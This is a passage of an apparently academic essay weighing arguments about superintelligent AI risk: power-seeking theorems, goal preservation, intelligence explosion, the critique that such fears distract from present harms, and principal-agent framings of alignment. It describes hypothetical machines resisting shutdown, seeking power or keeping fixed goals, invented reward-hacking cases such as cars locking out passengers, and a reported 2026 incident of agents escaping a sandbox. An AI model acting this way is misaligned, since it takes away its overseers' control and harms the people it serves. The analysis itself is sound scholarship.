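The argument holds only if the machine looks far ahead. Suppose it cared only about its reward one step later, and staying on led first to a corridor from which it could reach the rooms. It would compare being off with being in the corridor, and a random goal would be as likely to favour one as the other. The theorems also cover only optimal behaviour, which earns the highest possible reward, in models with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues concede that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They expect their main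 conclusions to carry over, and they conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they haven't proved either.

Designers choose a machine's rewards and training shapes its goals, so a count of all possible goals may be a poor guide to the few that a real machine could have. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

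A defender of instrumental convergence could argue that designers who choose goals for their usefulness may pick ones that favour staying on even more often than three times in four, because almost any useful job requires the machine to be running. Russell's coffee machine example doesn't depend on goals being drawn at random, but it does assume that the machine has no goal except coffee. The off-switch game shows how uncertainty about what people want can give a machine a reason to let them stop it.

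### Having power and seeking it

When Bostrom states the instrumental convergence thesis, he moves from the claim that something is useful to have to the claim that it is worth pursuing. Gallow and Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, both point out that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Similarly, a superintelligence whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop advanced technology first. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, thinks Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts can support the version of it that implies danger.

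Gallow uses decision theory to work out what a superintelligence would choose. He grants that its desires are a random sample of all possible desires, so that no outcome is more likely than another to satisfy them. It is then equally likely to prefer either act in any one-off choice between two.

This differs from the example of the three rooms because the machine there can choose its room. Suppose instead that staying on sends it to one of the three rooms at random, with equal probability. Staying on is then worth the average of the three rewards. With the same rewards as before, the machine prefers to stay on when being off is worth 0 or 3, and to switch off when being off is worth 6 or 10. Each choice is better in 12 of the 24 distributions.

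Gallow finds that a superintelligence with random desires would have three biases. It would lean towards acts that give it more choices later, which produces the three-in-four result, and towards keeping its desires as they are, as Bostrom thought. It would also lean towards acts that leave less to chance, because an act with a certain outcome may deliver what the agent wants most, while an act with many possible outcomes tends to have middling value. In Gallow's illustration of this third bias, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%, so the effect can be modest. This bias might even favour shutdown, since keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive could leave more to chance than ending its life.

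He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence, though in a particular case any of these may coincide with having more choices. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

A worried reader could answer with another of Gallow's results. If an agent with random desires has *n* acts to choose from, it picks any given one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. So if one of four available acts would be catastrophic, the agent would choose it at least 12.5% of the time, which would be an unacceptable risk in a power station. This minimum falls to about one in 524,000 for 20 acts, so the result doesn't show that catastrophe is likely, only that weak biases offer little reassurance if the goals are random. Gallow's argument is much more reassuring when combined with the point about training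 that he sets aside, but only if training gives the machine roughly the goal its designers intended.

An agent that does seek power may stop well short of killing everyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare it to a country, which can want power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The comparison is useful but optimistic, because countries also hold back for fear of retaliation, and Bostrom's superintelligence would have no such reason.

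### Whether it would question its goals

Müller and Cannon reduce the argument to two main premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the other is orthogonality. They think both are true but can't be used together, because they concern different kinds of intelligence. The premise about control concerns *general* intelligence, the human kind but more of it. Orthogonality concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They argue that a machine with general intelligence could ask whether its goals were any good, as people do, and might give up a monstrous one. A machine with only instrumental intelligence wouldn't threaten anyone, because, like a chess program, it would never consider anything outside its task.

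Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds ways to carry out an order, while the general keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They also imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go program. People who fear superintelligence expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary, because any machine able to think about its power supply should also be able to think about its goals.

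Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but thinks it would rarely change that goal. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It would switch if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it changed its goal, and promised to maintain 10¹⁷ of them if it did.

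Häggström replies that the machine can consider the statement that killing all humans has negative utility. But if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the statement is false whenever killing them leaves the number of wins unchanged, and a highly intelligent machine would see this. The reply would face a serious problem if there were objective moral truths that motivated anyone who understood them. Häggström admits that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, leaves some of the questions unsettled.

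Häggström's argument is stronger, and the military example supports it. The general gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, so her flexibility is instrumental too. To support Müller and Cannon, the example would need a general who questions whether the war is worth winning. Some generals do, but skill at winning wars doesn't by itself lead them to. Reflecting on goals also doesn't guarantee kindness. Müller and Cannon themselves say there are arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't endorse that view.

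Their objection still has some force against the assumption of stable goals. Häggström's paperclip machine keeps its goal because he has stipulated a single, fixed final goal that governs all its reasoning. Humans, the only general intelligence anyone has observed, don't seem to work that way. They have many goals, discover some late, and drop others without being able to explain why. Häggström attributes this to our confusion about what we want, and thinks a superintelligence would be clearer about its goals. He may be right, but he is guessing how somebody will build the machine.

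Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it. A person who gives up wanting to be a pianist, for example, isn't irrational for not practising afterwards.

A reader's comment on LessWrong's post about *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* plausibly answers that people may well build machines that use their current values to judge the whole future. Such a machine would count a change of goal as a loss before it happened, just as a devoted parent would refuse a pill that removed all love for their child, even if the parent would be content afterwards. Goal preservation would then come from the kind of preferences the machine has rather than from rationality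 alone, so here too the outcome depends on design and training.

### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

The claim that people can build a superintelligence seems to treat intelligence as something machines can have more and more of. Pinker disputed this in a 2026 open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had challenged him to a debate. The two had also disagreed in a 2022 exchange, in which, according to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker was more impressed by the blunders of the language model GPT-3 and Alexander by its abilities.

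In an argument that Alexander quotes in his reply, Pinker says the frightening scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. It is also limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only through observation and experiment.

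Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he needs no more philosophical claim than that. Human mental abilities correlate with one another, a pattern psychologists call *g* and Pinker himself has written about. Alexander cites similar findings in rats, primates and birds, and a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on any given benchmark, from grammar to software engineering. He grants that current systems are "spiky", far better than people at some things and worse at others, but expects that as they improve, even their weakest abilities will exceed the human level.

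He also borrows from a satirical 2017 paper. *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* gives a mock proof that no machine could ever be larger than a human, on the grounds that size has many dimensions and a snake is long but not tall. The conclusion is false, since a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person.

The joke is a good reply to anyone who thinks that things with many dimensions can't be compared. The statistical evidence is less decisive than it looks. AI models that score well on everything have mostly had more computing power and more data, which would produce a common factor even if the underlying skills were quite separate. Larger department stores likewise sell more shoes and more lamps, though nobody thinks that selling the two is one ability. Alexander's record of past predictions is harder to dismiss. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's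 simple errors, such as failing to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 overcame them.

The argument for danger depends on a machine being better than people at the particular things that would let it escape their control, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Intelligence doesn't have to be one quantity for this to happen, since the same machine could be bad at folding laundry. Alexander is therefore right that Pinker's point about many abilities doesn't rule out a dangerous machine, but a common factor across benchmarks doesn't show that one is coming. Alexander says nobody has a compelling reason to think progress will stop just below the human level, but nobody has a compelling reason to think it will continue far above that level either.

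### How quickly a machine could improve

Pinker's point about observation and experiment is a more serious difficulty for the intelligence explosion, since it casts doubt on how certain the explosion is. I. J. Good thought it would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity, because designing machines is one of those activities.

Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's ability by 10 points. If each later redesign adds 80% as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and the total gain never passes 50. If each adds 120% as much, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and ten redesigns add about 260. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, but an explosion occurs only if the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find.

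How long each redesign takes also matters. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than an engineer still has to wait for a factory to make new chips, or for a long training run to finish. If each round takes a year, even the faster series gives people ten years to notice what is happening.

Defenders of a fast intelligence explosion can reply that a machine researcher, unlike a human one, can be copied thousands of times, and that some improvements need only better software. These are good reasons to take rapid improvement seriously, but they don't put it beyond question. Much of the danger would remain even if progress were slower. People would have more chances to correct mistakes, which helps if they can recognise them and are willing to stop.

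### Learning from data and learning by acting

*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) approaches the subject from the machine learning of its day and argues that the usual definition of misalignment is too broad. Every technology has unintended consequences. Cars contribute to climate change, for example, and Netflix's recommendations led to binge-watching. If all of these count as misalignment, every technology is unsafe and the word is useless.

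They therefore distinguish two kinds of misalignment by whether the learner changes the world while it is optimising. They call misalignment *agnostic* when it does not, as with Netflix's system, which learned viewers' tastes from records, with the binge-watching coming later. Misalignment is *strategic* if the learner gets a higher reward by altering the world during its learning, as can happen in reinforcement learning outside a simulator.

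Their example of the strategic kind is a fleet of driverless cars that keep learning on public roads. The reward penalises accidents, driving below the legal speed and jerky movement, but the designers forgot to reward carrying passengers. One day all the cars stop. When the confused passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive off along the highway, smoothly and exactly at the legal speed. In a second example, a chatbot rewarded for making people happy learns that people are happier when they are less intelligent and steers its conversations accordingly, which might go unnoticed for a generation.

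Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that learning from a fixed set of data is never strategic, because the program's guesses during training can't change the examples it sees next. They conclude that the overwhelming majority of machine learning systems then in use were free of strategic misalignment. They also prove that if a person can recognise a bad outcome, what a program has learned in a simulator can be checked in a reasonable time. But they warn that a company could already create the problem with the technology of 2020, by training a decent product on data, releasing it, and letting it keep learning from the public through reinforcement.

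If their proof is right, most of the systems that people used in 2020 didn't fit the picture of an agent reshaping the world to suit its objective. Those systems could still do ordinary harm. A hiring program that learns from past decisions to mark down women is agnostic by this definition, and so is a benefits system that wrongly cuts off a family. The distinction is also less clear when a company retrains a recommendation system every week on what people watched, because what they watched depended partly on what the system recommended. No single round of training rewards the system for changing viewers' tastes, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could point out, but the changes may still build up.

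Their reassurance is also dated, because developers now routinely add reinforcement learning to the training of language models. Much of this training takes place in closed environments, and a simulator of the kind they recommend should keep it harmless as long as the environment stays closed. Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* describes the 2026 incident in which AI agents, which were not superintelligent, escaped the sandbox, or isolated environment, meant to contain them, reached the internet and coordinated with one another.

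### Three meanings of "speculative"

Critics who call the superintelligent agent speculative may mean that it doesn't exist yet, that nobody can test claims about it, or that it is improbable. A person can consistently make one of these complaints and reject the others.

Superintelligent agents don't exist yet, but that alone is a weak objection to studying their risks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues report that practitioners in 2020 generally thought it premature to discuss AI safety in any concrete way while artificial general intelligence didn't exist. Yet engineers assess the safety of a dam before it is built. They can work from its design, however, and nobody has a design for a superintelligence, so early work may address the wrong kind of machine.

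Some premises of this picture are easier to test than others. Researchers can test whether current models pursue goals across different tasks or resist shutdown, and they can measure how fast models improve. Mathematicians can check the power-seeking theorem, though only experiments can show how far it applies to trained systems. Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, so it is a matter for philosophical argument. The premise that mistakes would be permanent is the hardest to test, because testing it directly would mean causing the disaster.

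Pinker's remark that the discussion takes place in "the theater of the imagination" is fair when a writer assumes that every well-behaved model just hasn't had a chance to misbehave, since no result could then count against the theory. But it doesn't fairly describe writers who state in advance what evidence would change their minds. Although Gallow rejects much of Bostrom's argument, he asks for less speculation and more careful empirical work on the subject.

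Jerry Kaplan, the AI entrepreneur whom Mounk interviewed, considers the danger improbable. He puts human extinction by AI "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow" and calls it a made-up risk made famous by films. According to Mounk, Kaplan has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already be here, so he can't mean that the technology is too far off. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* also traces the fear to science fiction, and suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" to see how much more plausible the story becomes.

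Neither of these is a strong argument that the probability is low. A scenario familiar from films can still happen, and a technology that could save many lives could also kill many people. The comparison with aliens leaves out the fact that people are trying to build superintelligent AI. Kaplan would make a better case by giving reasons to doubt a particular premise, as Gallow does with instrumental convergence.

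Like Shulman and colleagues, Müller and Cannon point to the size of the possible loss, in case their own argument is mistaken. This is a sensible reason to investigate, but it applies equally to any catastrophe someone could invent, so there must also be some evidence that this one is more likely than the rest. The critics need evidence too, because if claims about superintelligence were impossible to test, nobody could be confident that the danger was small.

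## The argument that this picture distracts from present harms

Critics also argue that worry about superintelligence draws attention away from people whom existing systems already harm. This argument can hold even if superintelligence is probable, since a real danger can still get more attention than it deserves.

### How the charge developed

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made this argument in a 2016 New York Times opinion piece, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings from Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to a multitude of conferences, and she called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from algorithms with sexism and racism built into them. From the start, the complaint was partly about who gets to decide which risks are serious. In a passage quoted in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever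 by Half* (2017), she wrote that a machine "apex predator" may be the biggest risk for the affluent white men who dominate the discussion, but that for people who already face bias "the threats are here".

Later that year, in the journal *Nature*, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from systems already in use in hospitals and courtrooms (Crawford and Calo 2016). They said there was no agreed way to assess these systems' lasting effects on people, and they wanted researchers to study the whole setting in which a system operates. One of their examples is a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most cases but recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma put them at high risk. Finding the cause required knowing the hospital's admission rules.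 The hospital had always sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records the program learned from, which covered people who needed further care.

Crawford and Calo also criticised the use of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a person must choose whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it hits one person instead of five. Writers on driverless cars had taken it up enthusiastically, but Crawford and Calo thought it gave little help with larger questions, such as whether to spend the money on public transport instead, or how safe a car should be before it goes on the road. Driverless cars aren't superintelligent, so this criticism also applies to much of ordinary machine ethics.

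Baum (2016) described the dispute, then still fairly small, as a disagreement within AI, where many people thought superintelligence was irrelevant to the systems they knew. It became much more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors replied within days.

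Their reply, DAIR (2023), appeared on the website of the research institute that one of them, Timnit Gebru, had founded. They supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They blamed longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today. They complained that the letter did nothing about the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media or the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the reply, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

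The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton then left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". At the end of May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors, quoted by the philosopher Huw Price (2024) in *Big bang, low bar*, compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and thought they helped technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

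In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the eugenics movement through seven overlapping ideologies that they abbreviate as TESCREAL, among them transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they also argue that nobody can make an all-purpose system safe, because nobody can design adequate tests for a machine without a defined task. This engineering argument does not depend on their historical account. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything.

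The charge returned in the autumn of 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%, and Hinton told the BBC that this was "not unreasonable". An essay in the British magazine Prospect objected less to the number than to journalists' assumption that the people who make a technology must know best what it will do. The essay quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" would leave the companies' real power untouched. It accepts that AI poses serious risks, possibly including help with biological weapons, but points out that none of them requires a machine able to replace humanity.

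Crawford was responding to a philosopher and a few celebrities in 2016. Ten years later, critics were responding to employees of the companies that build the systems, so their argument depended much more on what those companies stand to gain.

### Attention, money and law

The distraction argument usually conflates five claims about the picture of a superintelligent agent: that it diverts public attention from present harms, that it diverts money and talent from them, that it distorts the law, that it benefits companies, and that it locates the danger in a machine's goals when the danger lies with the people who build and use the machine. Evidence for one claim may not support another.

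Attention to present harms can fall as a share of AI coverage while the number of stories about them rises. If newspapers print 100 stories about AI one year, 60 of them about present harms, and 300 the next year, 100 of them about present harms, the share falls from 60% to 33% but the number rises by 40. Critics and defenders could therefore each cite a figure in their favor. Settling the matter would require knowing how many stories about present harms newspapers would have printed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Experiments can get closer to this by showing some people headlines about catastrophe and comparing their worries with those of people who didn't see them. Researchers in Zurich who did this found that concern about present harms didn't fall, although an experiment on readers can't show how editors and ministers behave.

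A grant for research on superintelligence takes money from research on discrimination only if the donor would otherwise have funded that research. If the donor would have bought mosquito nets, the people who lose out are those at risk of malaria. The claim that one subject takes resources from the other is most plausible where a fixed budget or a small group of people has to cover both, as in a government office with ten posts. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report that critics think the other side has been better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions, while some on that side deny any imbalance. The critics would have good evidence if a funder closed a programme on present harms to open one on extinction, but evidence that most of the money for research on superintelligence came from donors new to AI would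 count against them.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) side with the critics on law. They reviewed 81 papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They say the idea already shapes policy, and their main American example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable. They quote its concern with catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". But the governor vetoed the bill, so it shows only that some legislators wanted to prepare for future dangers. Bareis and colleagues also say that the venture capitalists Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy through their ties to Vice President Vance. This claim is odd because they describe Andreessen as an accelerationist, someone who wants the technology to advance faster.

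To show that fear of superintelligence distorts lawmaking, a critic needs to identify a measure against present harms that lawmakers dropped or weakened because of that fear. The claim would look weak if the same legislatures kept passing laws on both present harms and superintelligence.

### Who gains from the warnings

Although Bristow and colleagues are trying to reconcile the two sides, they list many ways in which talk of existential risk helps technology companies. It attracts investors by making products sound powerful, and staff by making the work sound important. It gives executives a privileged hearing from regulators, and it may lead to expensive rules that only large firms can afford. It also lets companies call for controls on future machines while avoiding awkward questions about copyright, surveillance or pay. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* accuses the movement to build AGI of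 using the language of safety to evade accountability. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) warns against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters".

These advantages are real, but some of them conflict. *Nature*'s editors thought the warnings weakened the case for regulation, whereas other critics fear that they will lead to burdensome regulation that protects the largest firms. A company might escape one kind of rule and welcome another, but critics should say which effect they think is the main one.

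The advantages also don't show that executives issue warnings in order to profit, or that the warnings are false. A firm that builds flood walls gains from flood forecasts, but the forecasts can still be accurate. Bristow and colleagues make the more careful claim that well-meaning academics may promote corporate interests without intending to. Showing that the academics are sincere wouldn't refute this claim, because it doesn't assume bad faith.

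An opinion piece on ITWeb, a South African technology site, compares AI with tobacco and fossil fuels, where internal documents and research later showed what the companies had been doing. Similar documents from AI companies would be excellent evidence here too. But tobacco and fossil fuel companies played down the dangers of their products, while some AI executives advertise the dangers of theirs. Although the comparison is a good reason not to let an industry decide what counts as safe, it gives no reason to think the danger is imaginary.

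Another test of the companies' sincerity is whether they act on their warnings when doing so would cost them money. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* suggests that executives who believe present systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once. Scientific American describes the pledges that AI executives made that summer, after meeting President Biden, as toothless. An executive could answer that stopping alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival. Sincere and cynical executives would both give this answer, so a better test is how a company lobbies on a law that would also bind its rivals, since it couldn't then object that they would overtake it.

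### A machine's goals and people's decisions

The remaining claim is that this picture obscures human responsibility. The reply to the 2023 letter says that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". Gebru told TIME that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, which hides the poorly paid workers the industry depends on. The ITWeb article similarly argues that saying an AI agent has "gone rogue" when it behaves unexpectedly blames the machine for a failure of design or supervision, although people gave it its permissions and access.

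This claim could be true even if the first four were false. In a country where newspapers covered discrimination thoroughly, research on it was well funded, the law dealt with both present and future dangers, and companies gained nothing from talk of extinction, people might still explain every accident by what the machine was trying to do and never ask who had given it the passwords.

A researcher could test this claim by describing the same accident to two groups, telling one that an agent had escaped and the other that a company had left its credentials exposed, and asking both how much the company should pay. If the first group chose a lower amount, that would be good evidence for the critics. Investigators' reports and court judgments would also show whether anyone escapes blame because of the talk of goals. Counting articles or grants wouldn't test the claim.

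Concern about a machine's goals doesn't have to excuse the company responsible for it. Coxon, who fears superintelligence, blamed his employers by name, and SB 1047 would have made companies liable even though it was concerned with future machines. If a dog gets out and bites a child, the owner is responsible for leaving the gate open, even though the dog had its own reasons for biting. Careless permissions can explain how an agent got into a system, but they may not explain why it tried. A company that only corrects the permissions may see the same behaviour again by another route. The critics are right about who should answer for the damage, but that doesn't make the machine's goals irrelevant to preventing it.

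### The argument set out in premises

Most versions of the charge have appeared in opinion pieces and interviews, which rarely spell out each step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, try to supply the steps. They reconstruct the distraction argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
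   - technology executives dominate public discussion of policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame the discussion around future risks;
   - politicians concentrate on legislation about possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw anything away from present harms.

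Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT's success explains this more simply, since it would have made investors more eager and other people more worried. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of harm.

Executives are prominent, but academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by minimising risks, so their influence probably comes from wealth and power they already had. Swoboda and colleagues accept that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but they see it as normal commercial behaviour, not a result of talk about extinction.

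Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI complained that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, which suggests a wish to limit discussion of harm in general. The researchers add that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation.

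Governor Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, partly because its focus on the largest models overlooked the risks of smaller ones. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

They dispute the second premise, arguing that more attention to one subject doesn't always mean less for another. Someone alarmed about extinction may start reading about AI in general and learn about biased hiring. They concede that there will be some trade-offs, since removing bias from a dataset, for example, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported.

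The objection about causation is a good one, and most statements of the charge don't address it. But it also weakens the evidence against the charge. If ChatGPT increased interest in everything to do with AI, concern about present harms could have grown in 2023, but less than it would have without the talk of extinction. Steady or rising attention to discrimination therefore doesn't refute the critics, though it does make it less likely that this talk had a large effect.

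The reconstruction also makes the critics' argument harder to defend than it needs to be, because its second premise depends on all four effects together, and a critic needs only one. Someone can think that executives have captured the discussion without believing that fear of extinction raises investment. Google's response to its image generator is weak evidence too, because the pictures embarrassed Google in public, while the people who label data for AI companies are much easier to ignore.

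Swoboda and colleagues examine talk of human extinction, which includes fears that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon. That danger doesn't require a superintelligent agent, so their findings apply only indirectly to the picture of a machine with its own goals.

Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that provoked the critics. This is a reason to check the evidence carefully, which readers can do because it consists mainly of news reports, laws and published figures. A greater limitation is that the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, so it can't show what happened after predictions of extinction reached the evening news in 2026.

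Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct what they call the Argument from Human Frailty, according to which AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, malice and poor regulation. On this view, society already has good reasons to correct those failings, so it has little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes a related point, that an AI system in charge of nuclear weapons would be more likely to cause a disaster if it were flawed and not very intelligent. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They add that if every harm from technology counts as human frailty, the argument's first premise is trivially true and gives no guidance on what to do.

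### How probable a disaster must be

Price's objection to the *Nature* editorial comes from risk management. The more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, a principle he shortens to "big bang, low bar". How much evidence people demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Hospital emergency rooms accept many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while criminal courts acquit some guilty people so that they convict fewer innocent ones.

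His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its rubber seals had warned that cold weather might make the seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman questioned for the official inquiry estimated the risk at about one in 100.

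For AI, Price suggests a stricter standard. Airlines make about 100,000 commercial flights a day, and if three a year end in a serious accident, the risk is very roughly one in ten million per flight. He would treat that as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might end the species. With eight billion people alive, even a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths, and Hubinger's 10% would amount to 800 million.

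Price argues that *Nature*'s editors couldn't have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with the confidence that such high stakes demand, particularly when Stuart Russell and other leading scientists take it seriously. He doesn't claim that the danger is real. He also sees no reason why people can't deal with short-term and long-term risks together.

A critic can answer that the principle covers when to take a risk seriously but not how much time to give it. The editors could accept the principle and still think that extinction had taken up too much of the discussion in 2023. This reply is fair, but it defends a milder position than the editors took in their headline, where they told people to stop talking about the subject.

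The critic can also ask where the probabilities come from. The engineers who warned about *Challenger* had worked on the seals that failed, and Price admits that nobody has that kind of experience with a machine that doesn't exist. He answers the familiar objection that anyone can invent a terrible enough catastrophe by saying that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. But a high estimate deserves weight only if the person giving it has some basis for it, and skill at building language models may not provide one. The linguist Emily Bender, another co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", was making this point when she complained in Prospect about how the news coverage had constructed expertise.

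Price's principle may even count against some of the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues report that *Nature*'s editors feared that talk of an all-powerful machine would push countries into a race to build it, making war more likely. If there is even a small chance that such talk makes a catastrophe more likely, a cautious person should worry about the talk as well. This is one of the critics' better replies, though they rarely put the argument this way, perhaps because it requires taking catastrophe seriously.

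Another disagreement is about timing. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and asks whether extinction from AI is as pressing as the war in Ukraine or climate change. The size of a disaster doesn't settle when people should start to prepare for it. Price answers that decisions made now may limit later choices. This is plausible for laws and institutions, but less so for technical work on a machine whose design nobody knows.

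### Two camps that overlap

Bristow and colleagues think the quarrel between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" rests on a caricature of both. The usual labels, "near-term" for ethics and "long-term" for safety, are misleading because discrimination will probably persist for decades and systems that people can't control may do serious damage within ten years. Many people fit neither group, including accelerationists, the open-source community and much of the world outside the rich countries.

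People in the safety camp think it much more likely than people in the ethics camp do that someone will eventually build an agent nobody can control. They also tend to count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while people in the ethics camp give priority to those who bear most of the harm now. Two people could therefore agree on how likely each risk is and still disagree about which work to fund.

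But the camps oppose some of the same things, such as commercial pressure and weak accountability, and they support many of the same policies. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that solving current problems could help prevent extinction. The reply to the pause letter, for example, calls for companies to document their training data. Such records would help somebody looking for racial bias as well as somebody checking whether a model has learned how to make a virus.

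Cooperation has limits, because an auditor with one week may still have to choose between the two searches. Some critics also reject cooperation entirely. Others would accept it if the safety camp admitted that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies whether or not the risk is real. The camp could admit this without giving up any of its views about superintelligence.

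## Redefining alignment for systems already in use

Another response to the critics keeps the value alignment problem but drops the superintelligent agent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, by the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2025), covers superintelligence and the control problem in an appendix, after long discussions of bias, opacity and the human costs of AI. In a review of the book, Nyrup (2026) reports that LaCroix considers alignment one of the most pressing issues in AI ethics, for reasons unrelated to machines more intelligent than people.

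### When one party acts for another

Like Bostrom, LaCroix starts from the principal-agent problem in economics. LaCroix's 2022 paper, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, gives the example of a driver (the principal) who takes a badly running car to a mechanic (the agent). She wants to pay only for necessary repairs, but he earns more from unnecessary ones.

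The mechanic can exploit this difference because he knows more about cars. If she knew everything he knew and could watch him work, she could agree to pay for exactly the repairs she would have chosen herself. Economists distinguish three kinds of missing information that can get in the way of such a contract:

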